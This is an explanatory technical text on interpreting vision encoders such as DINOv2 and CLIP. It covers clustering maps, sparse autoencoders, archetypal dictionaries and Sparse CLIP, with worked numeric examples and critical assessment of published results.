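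Networks trained without black boxes could also react to one. Adding a box near the liver left the map unchanged, but one over a lung altered it, and the change was larger in the network trained with augmentation. Boubekki and colleagues conjecture that a box affects the encoder only if it covers something important.

This evidence is more a demonstration than a measurement, since it consists of maps for two X-rays. A simpler explanation for the missing organs may also be that there were too few clusters. Ten clusters have to cover all the variation in 200 images, and if the box produces very large differences in the activations, several may go to the box and its surroundings, leaving too few to separate the organs. The encoder could then still represent the lungs, which could be checked with a probe for lung tissue.

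### Registers and the background

Boubekki and colleagues also used NAVE to study the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues had traced to the encoder storing global information. On four example images, the maps of DINOv2 encoders contained irregular patches, mostly in the background, and some remained in the models with registers. NAVE normalises every token to length 1, so these patches cannot come from their tokens' length alone, and the tokens must also point in unusual directions.

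Registers improved localisation on VOC07 only slightly, from 66.0% to 66.5% for ViT-S and from 63.8% to 65.7% for ViT-B. Boubekki and colleagues infer that the artefacts mainly affect the background, which is plausible and agrees with where Darcet and colleagues found most high-norm tokens. However, the localisation score depends only on the segment that best fits an object, so it doesn't directly measure what happens in the background. The small change could also mean that these two encoders had few artefacts without registers. Counting the irregular patches inside and outside the true boxes would test the inference more directly.

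### Choosing the number of clusters

The user has to choose K, and no single value is always best. For the supervised ViT-S, five clusters gave the best localisation on VOC07, but seven were better than five on COCO (66.1% against 64.1%), perhaps because COCO photographs contain more objects. Boubekki and colleagues could compare these values because they had the true bounding boxes. Someone inspecting an encoder on unlabelled images can't make that comparison, and a different K can change what the map seems to show. In one photograph, a motorbike's grey fuel tank and some grey chairs shared a cluster until K reached 10.

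Random starting centroids also cause variation. Boubekki and colleagues noticed little of it, but their scores for the same DINO encoder on VOC12, a similar collection, are 62.3% in one table and 64.3% in another. Even runs with similar scores could have different clusters, because they could divide the background differently and still outline the same object.

Averaging the maps from repeated clustering runs can show which boundaries are reliable. Boubekki and colleagues made 20 maps of a photograph of a person in front of a car, filled each segment with its average colour, and averaged the maps. With five clusters, the person's outline was visible for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for an untrained network or one trained on STL-10. They attribute this to a "person" class in ImageNet. But the usual 1,000-class version has only a few specialised classes of people, such as "scuba diver",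 so the many photographs that happen to include people may be a better explanation.

### One cluster for each location

Even with a good K and a stable result, k-means puts each location in exactly one cluster. A patch of a dog's ear may be furry, brown, in shadow and part of an animal. K-means could group it with other ears, other brown things or other shadows, but the map would show only one of these similarities. Showing them all would require a separate cluster for every combination of properties. Ten properties that can each be present or absent have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each additional property doubles that number.

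This matters more if encoders store many features in superposition, because a single activation is then a sum of several features. A cluster's centroid averages these sums, so it may mix a feature that all the members share with others that only happen to be common among them, and the two kinds can't be told apart from the cluster alone.

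## Dictionary learning: describing activations as sums of a few directions

If an encoder represents ten kinds of object, ten colours and ten textures, k-means would need up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 clusters to show all three properties of a patch. Dictionary learning needs only thirty directions because it describes each activation as a sum, such as "dog" plus "brown" plus "furry". Each direction is called an atom, the full set of atoms is the dictionary, and the coefficients that rebuild an activation are its code.

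### The shared factorisation problem

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write clustering and dictionary learning as versions of one problem:

$$\min_{Z,\,D} \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of A is an activation, each row of D is an atom, and each row of Z is the code for the activation in the same row of A. The expression sums the squared differences between the activations and their reconstructions.

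Take the four patches from the k-means example, and let the atoms be (1, 0) for "grass" and (0, 1) for "dark":

| Patch | Activation | Coefficient of "grass" | Coefficient of "dark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright fur | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dark fur | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Bright grass | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Dark grass | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |

Two atoms rebuild all four activations exactly, while the best two clusters leave a total squared distance of 4. Each patch's code also records both of its properties.

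Minimising the error is not enough to fix the atoms. As with a network's neurons, the axes can change without affecting the result, because (ZR)(R⁻¹D) equals ZD for any invertible matrix R. Each method therefore adds constraints, and these determine what kind of unit it finds:

| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the atoms |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, as in ACE | One coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0 | None |
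| PCA | None | Perpendicular to one another, with length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), as in CRAFT | No negative coefficients | No negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes them, and only a few are not 0 | None in the standard version |

PCA can have at most as many atoms as the activation has dimensions, and nearly every atom contributes to every activation. It also uses negative coefficients, so in the example it would describe bright fur as the average patch minus some grass and some darkness, which is correct but awkward to read.

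NMF only allows addition, so an atom cannot cancel part of another, and atoms tend to look like parts of a whole. CRAFT applies NMF to the activations of an image classifier. NMF needs activations without negative entries, so it works on the ReLU activations of a convolutional network but not directly on those of a vision transformer. For transformers, researchers use variants such as Semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the atoms, and Convex-NMF, which makes each atom a weighted average of real activations.

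Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared these two variants with several SAEs on four encoders, including DINO and SigLIP. With the same number of active atoms, the SAEs rebuilt the activations more accurately. SAEs are also easier to train on large collections because they learn from small batches. But two training runs can produce quite different dictionaries.

### The linear representation hypothesis

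A sum of a few atoms is a good description only if the activations really have that structure. The linear representation hypothesis makes this assumption precise. In the version that Fel and colleagues use for DINOv2, an activation a with d entries satisfies the hypothesis if there are c atoms of length 1, written D₁ to D_c, and a code z such that

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i D_i, \qquad c \gg d, \qquad \max_{i \neq j} |D_i \cdot D_j| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_0 \le k \ll c$$

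The first condition after the sum requires many more atoms than dimensions. The second requires any two atoms to be nearly perpendicular, with ε as the largest dot product allowed. The last requires ‖z‖₀, the number of nonzero coefficients, to be at most k. The large number of atoms allows superposition, and the small k makes it possible to recover the features from the sum.

The strength of the hypothesis depends on k and ε. If k were 768, any 768 linearly independent atoms could rebuild every activation of a Base-size encoder, so we would learn nothing about the encoder from the sum. With k = 8, the hypothesis is a strong claim. It is a further assumption that a person can name the atoms, and this could be false even if the hypothesis were exactly true.

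### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder of its own, both much smaller than the vision encoder it describes. For an activation a, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big((a - b)W + \beta\big), \qquad \hat{a} = zD + b$$

W, D, b and β are learned. The SAE's encoder computes one score per latent, and the function σ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder then adds up the atoms, weighted by the remaining scores, to get the rebuilt activation â.

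Stevens and colleagues use the basic version, in which σ is ReLU and training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The second term, called the L1 penalty, favours codes with small coefficients and drives many of them to zero. A larger λ gives sparser codes and less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three atoms: "fur" (1, 0), "brown" (0, 1) and "wheel" (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, let b and β be zero and let the SAE's encoder take the dot product of the activation with each atom. For a token with activation (2, 1), these products are 2, 1 and −2. ReLU turns them into the code (2, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), which equals the original activation.

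The code (2.6, 1.8, 1) also rebuilds this token exactly, but it implies that the patch contains some wheel. The L1 penalty rules out this code because its coefficients add up to 5.4 instead of 3. However, the penalty also shrinks correct coefficients. With λ = 0.2, the correct code (2, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.6, while (1.9, 0.9, 0) has a loss of 0.02 + 0.56 = 0.58, so the SAE would learn coefficients that are too low for both fur and brown.

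The TopK rule avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest scores. It gives every token the same number of latents, though, and a patch of blank sky probably needs fewer than a patch of a crowded street. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so that k is only the average. Take the token (2, 1) together with a second token, (0.5, 0), and allow one latent per token on average:

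| Rule | Code for (2, 1) | Code for (0.5, 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | (2, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| BatchTopK | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

BatchTopK gives both latents to the first token, where they reduce the error most. After training, users usually replace the batch limit with a fixed threshold, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

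A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss. It requires the first 1,000 atoms, say, to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first 8,000, and then all 32,000:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat{a}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

where â₁:ₘ uses only the first m atoms. In a large dictionary, a single "dog" latent may otherwise give way to dozens of latents for breeds. The nested loss encourages broad properties to stay among the first atoms, with finer ones later.

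All these versions compute the code in one step, which makes them fast but inexact. If fur and wheel are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8), and the example's encoder scores each at only 0.4 because the two atoms partly cancel. Learned weights can reduce such errors but usually cannot remove them for every combination of atoms. Older dictionary methods adjust each code over many steps and can correct for the overlap.

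### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary has 32,000 atoms, about 42 for each of the 768 activation dimensions. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes codes with a single-layer encoder and BatchTopK, which keeps eight latents per token on average.

Fel and colleagues make every atom a weighted average of real activations by setting D = SC. The rows of C are the centroids of their 128,000 k-means clusters, and each row of S has non-negative entries that add up to 1. This keeps atoms from pointing in directions that the encoder never produces.

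An average image has 2,088 active coefficients, 96 times fewer than its 200,448 raw activation values, or 48 times fewer counting the index of each active atom. The 32,000 atoms contain about 24.6 million numbers, but these are the same for every image. Since R² is above 0.88, the codes leave less than 12% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

The average of eight active latents includes some that don't describe what is in the image. Three are weakly active across the whole data set and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Another is active only on the class token, for every image, and seems only to identify that token. These latents conflict slightly with the hypothesis, because a feature that is always present is not sparse.

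A rebuilt activation may be close to the original and still lack something a task needs. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested this by training linear classifiers on SAE codes for the class token. With DINOv2, the codes did slightly better than the original vectors on ImageNet photographs (83.8% against 83.2%), but much worse on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes (66.3% against 75.2%). The SAE had learned only from ImageNet photographs, so its dictionary may have lacked good atoms for some of what the encoder represents in art. With a ResNet, the codes did worse on photographs too. A dictionary can therefore describe activations well for one kind of image and poorly for another, which matters when inspecting a general-purpose encoder with a specialised collection of images.

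### Which atoms each task uses

If a task's output is linear in the activations, it is easy to calculate how much each atom contributes. Let W be the task's weights, with one column per output. Replacing A with ZD gives

$$AW \approx (ZD)W = Z(DW)$$

Each entry of DW is the dot product of an atom's vector and an output's vector, and gives the effect of one unit of that atom on that output. Fel and colleagues multiply this effect by the atom's average coefficient to measure the atom's importance. An atom with an average coefficient of 0.02 and an effect of 3 scores 0.06. One with an average of 0.0001 and an effect of 10 scores only 0.001, although it may determine the answer in the few images where it is active. Ranking atoms by this measure favours common ones, which is a drawback for finding rare faults.

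Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation, which used more than depth estimation. Fel and colleagues note that this is probably due in part to the number of outputs, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and each can use its own atoms. The kinds of atoms each task uses are more informative than how many it uses.

The most important latents for classifying an object usually include one that is active on the object and an "Elsewhere" latent. Besides the rabbit latent, Fel and colleagues show examples for foxes and cats. They also covered parts of each image to see which parts the "Elsewhere" latent depends on. The resulting maps marked the animal, even though the latent was active around it.

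Fel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a learned negation, meaning "the object exists, but this token is not part of it", and suggest that spreading the evidence makes DINOv2 more robust when something hides part of the object. The SAE could also contribute to the pattern. Suppose every token carries the information that the image contains a rabbit. The latent for this information could be among the strongest on a background token, which has little else to encode, while a token on the rabbit might have stronger latents for ears, fur and eyes. The limit on active latents would then remove the general latent from the token on the rabbit. Checking the latent's score before the limit is applied would help distinguish the two explanations.

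For segmentation, the 50 most important latents were all active in a narrow band along the outlines of objects. They responded to different things, such as animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins.

For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues altered images to remove particular cues and recorded which latents changed. For example, they blurred small regions to suppress shadows, and used another filter to keep mainly the lines of perspective. One group of latents responded to converging lines, another to shadows, and a third to changes in texture or sharpness. People use similar cues to judge depth with one eye closed. However, in a blog post on the same work, Fel and colleagues say that most of the depth latents respond to a mixture of cues.

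These results show how a dictionary can add to what a probe finds. A linear probe for depth would have shown that depth can be decoded from DINOv2, but not that shadows and perspective contribute through different directions, unless someone had already thought to test for them.

### Changing one latent at a time

Stevens and colleagues use SAEs to test whether a latent affects a model's output. They compute a token's code z and the reconstruction error e = a − â, change one or more coefficients to get z′, rebuild the activation and add the error back. The rest of the model then runs on the result:

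$$a' = e + \hat{a}' = a + (z' - z)D$$

Lowering one coefficient by 2 subtracts twice its atom from the activation, because the terms for the unchanged latents cancel. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. An inaccurate dictionary therefore doesn't directly damage the model's output, but its directions may be the wrong ones to test.

Stevens and colleagues selected the blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay and used an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on CLIP, to find a corresponding latent. Its other top images also showed blue feathers. Reducing this latent changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch of a beach photograph encoded by DINOv2. A linear segmentation model then relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels for the rest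 of the scene hardly changed.

TCAV's sensitivity S measures how a class score responds to a tiny step along a concept's direction, and the SAE test that Stevens and colleagues use takes a larger step of the same kind. They therefore seem to overstate the contrast when they argue that TCAV can only find correlations, whereas an SAE makes causal tests possible. The more important difference is that a TCAV user has to supply example images of the concept, while an SAE learns its directions without being given a concept.

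They also compared what SAEs found in CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP had latents for Brazil (active on the flag, Rio de Janeiro and the paving of Copacabana) and for accidents (active on photographs and cartoons of crashes). The closest latents they found in DINOv2 were unreliable. The one that responded to their Brazilian images was most active on pictures of lamps. They conclude that training with captions teaches CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they searched by hand through only one dictionary per encoder, and a missing latent does not show that the information is absent. DINOv2 might represent Brazil by a combination of latents, or a second training run might produce a single latent for it. Linear probes for the same concepts would be a better test.

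The evidence from interventions also consists mostly of selected examples, with no count of how often an intervention fails. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a systematic measurement of how far CLIP's latents can steer its output. It also uses the latents to defend against typographic attacks, and claims the best results to date. In these attacks, someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else, and CLIP classifies the picture by the word.

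### What adaptation changes in CLIP

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, used an SAE to study the effects of adapting CLIP to a new task. Their SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 latents and takes as input all the tokens from the second-to-last layer of a Base-size CLIP encoder. Each latent can be displayed as a map over the image's patches, along with the ImageNet photographs that activate it most. One latent detected the written word "MILK".

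They first checked that the latents matter to CLIP's predictions. Replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Removing the latents most often active for a class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random latents had little effect.

They then compared CLIP with MaPLe, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few learned tokens to its image and text encoders. Better accuracy after adaptation could mean that the encoder detects new properties, or that the model connects the properties it already detected to the right classes. To find out, Lim and colleagues ran the same SAE on both models and counted the latents that were highly active for each class:

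| Images | Accuracy, CLIP | Accuracy, MaPLe | Latents high in both | High only in CLIP | High only in MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 84.9% | 87.3% | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

For flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points with almost no change in which latents were highly active. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from new connections between existing latents and classes. Satellite images were the main exception among the 11 data sets they tested. Accuracy did not improve on flower classes that MaPLe had not seen in training (69.3% before adaptation and 68.4% after), as expected if adaptation had mainly learned connections for particular classes.

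The method favours this conclusion because the SAE learned its atoms from unadapted CLIP, so it may have no atom for a property that only the adapted encoder represents. Such a property would end up in the reconstruction error or appear as a mixture of old latents. Training another SAE on the adapted encoder would show how much the comparison missed. The result is still useful because it separates a change in perception from a change in prediction, which accuracy alone cannot do.

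### Links between layers

A dictionary for one layer does not show how the encoder computed the latents in that layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) addresses this by training TopK SAEs on every layer of three encoders (a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP) and estimating how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. It uses the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its result.

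For a latent u and a latent v in the following layer, the importance of the link between them for a class score m is approximately

$$I(u \to v) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial v} \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u')$$

where u′ is the median value of u over the data set. If u is 2 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to v, and each unit of v adds 3 to the class score, then the link contributes 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The method selects the most important latents in the last layer, then the latents in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on back to the start. The selected latents and their links form a circuit.

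For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in the supervised transformer began with latents for green. Latents for round shapes appeared by layer 6, latents for round fruit by layer 8, and a latent specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Most people would guess this order, so the example is easy to believe, but it is weak evidence that the circuit's links are right.

The quantitative test is more convincing. It measures how much of the class score the circuit accounts for on its own, averaged over different circuit sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images:

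| Units in the circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Latents did much better than neurons in all three encoders, which supports the view that the dictionary's directions are better units for describing the computation. The evidence for individual links is weaker. Removing the selected latents in one layer of the supervised transformer reduced the selected latents in later layers by 54.5% on average, but the reduction was 35.6% even in randomly chosen circuits. The circuits also depend on a correction for noisy gradients. Without it, the first figure for selected latents falls from 94.1% to 74.2%.

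A circuit can also contain an error term, which stands for everything the SAE failed to reconstruct in a layer. One such term contributes to the result in the circuit for a latent that detects the left side of objects, but nobody can say what the term represents. The method also averages each latent over all tokens and does not explain the attention steps. It can therefore show that "green" contributed to "Granny Smith", but not which patches the information came from or how it moved between them, which would be the most interesting part of the circuit for an "Elsewhere" latent.

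The circuits did help correct a known fault. In ImageNet, photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti latent that led to "freight car". For each of seven classes, the researchers removed the misleading latent they had found. A score for telling real members of a class from images that only had the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all the training images of a class reached a score of 0.917. The seven classes were already known to have such problems, so the experiment does not show how often a user would notice an unsuspected one.

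### Training the encoder to be sparse

Post-hoc SAEs always lose some information. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the encoder's own output sparse. It widens CLIP's final layer from 768 to 55,296 numbers and applies ReLU so that no entry is negative. Training still uses CLIP's contrastive loss, with no reconstruction and no sparsity penalty.

Removing negative entries leads to sparse vectors because contrastive training lowers the similarity of images and captions that do not match. Without negative entries, the lowest possible cosine similarity is 0, and two vectors, such as those for a photograph of a dog and the caption "a red car", reach it only if they have no active entries in common. With enough entries available, most can stay at zero for any one image. Qin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that non-negative contrastive learning is equivalent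 to NMF, which connects their method to the shared factorisation problem.

Qin and colleagues trained a large transformer on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. On average, only 0.66% of the entries in its representation were active, or about 365 per image. The model's average accuracy on six general classification tests was 75.6%, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It was slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%) and on finding the right image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. If so, the representation is easier to read partly because it contains less about the rest of the scene. The sparse model's wider layer also adds 14% more parameters to the image encoder, and they acknowledge that this could account for some of the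 accuracy.

Because images and captions use the same entries, a user can name an entry by finding the words that activate it most. Qin and colleagues did this with 98,619 words and found entries for words including "dog", "British" and "David Beckham". In saved copies of the model from different stages of training, they found that the meaning of an entry can change completely. The David Beckham entry had earlier responded most to "goatee" and then to "Ryan Gosling". They also connected the encoder to a language model and made the language model describe a dog as a cat by changing a few entries.

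The main objection is that studying Sparse CLIP explains a different model from the ones already in use. Qin and colleagues say that their findings about it do not transfer directly to existing CLIP models. A hospital that already uses a CLIP encoder would learn nothing certain about it from a sparse one, and most users cannot afford to retrain on 2.2 billion pairs. Concept bottleneck models have the same limitation and, unlike Sparse CLIP, also need a list of concepts in advance. Sparse CLIP also changes only the final output, so the earlier layers are as hard to interpret as in any other transformer.

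An SAE's reconstruction doesn't fully match the original model either, as the drop from 68.25% to 64.82% with PatchSAE shows. But a researcher can measure that difference directly, because the SAE's output and the original activation are vectors in the same space. Sparse CLIP's vectors can't be compared this way with those of the models people already use, but researchers could test how they relate to those of the ordinary CLIP that Qin and colleagues trained for comparison. If linear probes on the ordinary CLIP's vectors could predict most of Sparse CLIP's entries for new images, that would suggest that the two encoders represent much the same things. Sparse CLIP's readable entries could then suggest what to look for in the ordinary CLIP.

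## Whether a dictionary describes the encoder or the method

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately even if its atoms depend heavily on the method that found them. If two runs on the same encoder give different atoms, at least some of the difference comes from the method. Even if the atoms match, the method may be the reason.

### When the data allow only one dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the activations and the method's assumptions together allow only one solution, apart from the order of the atoms. Suppose that every rabbit token has the activation (2, 1) and every bear token has (1, 2), where the first number measures fur and the second measures brown. Two dictionaries rebuild these activations exactly, and neither needs negative coefficients:

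| Dictionary | Atoms | Active atoms per token |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | "fur" (1, 0) and "brown" (0, 1) | 2 |
| Animals | "rabbit" (0.89, 0.45) and "bear" (0.45, 0.89) | 1 |

Allowing only one active atom per token makes the dictionary identifiable, because the animals are then the only solution. But that dictionary would still be the wrong description if the encoder computed fur and brown separately. More generally, Fel, Lubana and colleagues cite theorems showing that an autoencoder's latents are guaranteed to match the factors behind the data only if its assumptions fit how those factors produced the data.

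Different results from two training runs do not prove that several dictionaries fit equally well, because one or both runs may have stopped at an imperfect solution. A user with only one dictionary faces the same practical problem either way.

### How far two runs agree

To compare two dictionaries D and D′ with c atoms of length 1, Fel, Lubana and colleagues pair each atom in one with a different atom in the other, choose the pairing π with the highest total similarity, and average the cosines:

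$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} D_i \cdot D'_{\pi(i)}$$

Each method was trained four times on the same data, with only the random seed changed. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored about 0.5. Changing 5% or 10% of the data gave a similar result.

As a first approximation, they take 0.5 to mean that half the atoms persist and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. But very different sets of matches have the same average:

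| Case | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the atoms persist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every atom turns by 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first case, a user could trust half of the dictionary completely. In the second, no atom would be exactly reproducible, but each would have a partial match in the other run. One of the paper's examples suggests that partial matches do occur. The second most important atom for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its match in another run. Fel, Lubana and colleagues treat this atom as having no counterpart, but it still adds 0.58 to the total.

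Chance also contributes a little, since the best pairing with 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average cosine of roughly 0.1. Unlike the average, a histogram of the matched cosines would show how many atoms persist.

### Archetypal SAEs

An Archetypal SAE (A-SAE) makes every atom a weighted average of real activations, as in the 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2. The atoms therefore stay inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the activations. For three points in a plane, the hull is the filled triangle between them.

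As in that dictionary, k-means centroids (the rows of a matrix C) stand in for the full set of activations. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, also lets each atom move slightly outside the hull:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of W holds the weights for one atom. Λ holds the extra displacements, and a parameter δ limits their size. Training changes W and Λ but leaves C fixed. The rest of the SAE stays the same, so the constraint works with TopK and other designs.

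Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2:

| Method | R² | Stability | Distance from real activations | Highest cosine between two atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.839 | 0.710 | 0.451 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.087 | 0.999 |
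| RA-SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.060 | 0.973 |

JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The distance column gives 1 minus the cosine between each atom and its nearest real activation, averaged over the atoms. RA-SAE is about as stable as the two older methods and rebuilds activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

Its atoms also resemble one another more. About 17% of their total squared length lies along a single direction, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE (calculated from the paper's stable ranks, 5.89 and 141.6). A shared direction can raise the cosine between any two atoms, even unrelated ones, so it may account for part of the gain in stability, but it is unlikely to explain a score of 0.927 by itself.

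### Two benchmarks with known targets

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also compared atoms with targets from outside the dictionary. Their plausibility benchmark uses the weight vectors of a trained classifier. For each class, it finds the atom with the highest cosine to the class's weight vector, then averages these cosines over all classes. The following scores for RA-SAE are for its loosest setting, δ = 1:

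| Encoder | TopK, 512 atoms | RA-SAE, 512 atoms | TopK, 32,000 atoms | RA-SAE, 32,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

RA-SAE did much better than TopK with large dictionaries, but worse on ConvNeXt with 512 atoms. Chance cannot explain the large gains, since the best of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given class vector. The k-means centroids might explain them, because a class's weight vector often points roughly towards the class's average activation, and a centroid may already be close to that average. Scoring the centroids on their own would show how much the SAE adds.

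The second benchmark tests identifiability with collages. Each of its twelve data sets has 9 to 20 objects, such as different gems, and each image combines four of them. An SAE with exactly as many atoms as there are objects trains on the encoder's pooled activations for 2,000 collages. For each object, the benchmark finds the latent and threshold that best predict whether the object is in an image. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 81.4% for TopK, 94.5% for RA-SAE and 94.8% for A-SAE. Results for the other three encoders were similar.

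Always answering "absent" would score 56% with nine objects and 80% with twenty, so TopK may have recovered very little. The improvement with the archetypal methods is large by comparison, but the task may suit them, because averaging all the collages that contain a ruby cancels much of the variation from the other gems. The SAE also starts with the correct number of atoms, which nobody knows for a real encoder. And a dictionary with atoms for "red" and "round" could lose points even if the encoder represented gems that way.

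### Whether agreement brings a dictionary closer to the truth

The argument for the archetypal constraint is that an atom far from all real activations may not describe anything the encoder does. Changing activations along such a direction might not affect any mechanism in the network, or might have effects that never occur with real images. RA-SAE avoids these atoms with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and it does better on both benchmarks, neither of which measures agreement between runs. We would have no reason to expect these improvements if the constraint had only forced the runs to agree on arbitrary atoms.

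However, it is easy to make runs agree without making the dictionary more accurate. For example, running an ordinary TopK SAE twice with the same random seed would give a stability of 1. Convex-NMF is a more realistic example, and it also builds atoms from weighted averages of activations. It had the highest stability on DINOv2 but the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the collages, at 76.5%.

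The constraint can also exclude the right features. The hull of the rabbit and bear activations is the line segment between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Neither "fur" nor "brown" points towards this segment, so an A-SAE could find the animals but not the properties. More generally, if every activation is a sum of several features, a pure feature may be unlike any real activation, and a small distance from real activations would then be a poor sign that a dictionary has found the right features.

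Centring the activations removes this problem, but the constraint can then no longer exclude directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues standardised the activations, which normally gives every dimension a mean of zero. If the activations also vary in every direction, their hull contains zero in its interior, along with a short enough vector in any direction. For example, the hull of activations at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) is a square that contains (0.3, 0.4), which has the same direction as (0.6, 0.8). The same applies to k-means centroids, because their average weighted by cluster size is also zero.

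The hull constraint may therefore matter less than the atoms' starting points. In the published code, each atom starts at one of the centroids, so runs that share centroids start with the same atoms. The paper does not state whether each run computed its own centroids. Starting ordinary TopK SAEs from those centroids would show how much of the agreement between runs comes from the constraint.

The paper's theoretical bound does not settle this either. It allows two dictionaries of k atoms learned from the same activations A to differ by up to 2√k‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. With a million activations of length 1, ‖A‖ is 1,000, so the bound is 2,000√k. Two sets of k atoms of length at most 1 can never differ by more than 2√k, so the bound does not rule out even complete disagreement.

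The benchmark results are better evidence for Archetypal SAEs than the method's stability is. They make it plausible that the method finds more useful directions, at least for classes and whole objects, but they do not show that it recovers the encoder's own features.

### Common and rare atoms in image-text embeddings

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) examined which atoms change between runs. They trained five BatchTopK SAEs, each with 4,096 atoms, on SigLIP 2's vectors for whole images and captions. The average stability was 0.16. They ranked the atoms by energy, the average coefficient over the data set. The top 512 atoms accounted for about 99% of the total energy, and their stability was 0.92.

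If the top 512 atoms average 0.92, the other 3,584 must average about 0.05, which is no better than chance, to give 0.16 overall. In this case, the low average means that only a minority of atoms persist.

Energy depends on the size of a latent's coefficients as well as how often it is active, so a latent with a coefficient of 10 in 1% of images has the same energy as one with a coefficient of 0.5 in 20%. The stable atoms typically represented common things such as "red" or "two women", whereas many low-energy atoms had coherent but rare meanings, such as "yaks". Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that SAEs do not find these low-energy atoms consistently because they contribute so little to reconstruction. This makes fault-finding harder, because an X-ray encoder could have a latent for a mark that appears in one image in a thousand, and a second run might not find it.

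The dictionary also depends on the SAE's training data. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures of images and captions, from five images per caption to five captions per image. The number of atoms for each kind of input changed with the mixture, but the high-energy atoms stayed much the same. A large number of atoms for a topic may therefore reflect the SAE's training data more than the encoder.

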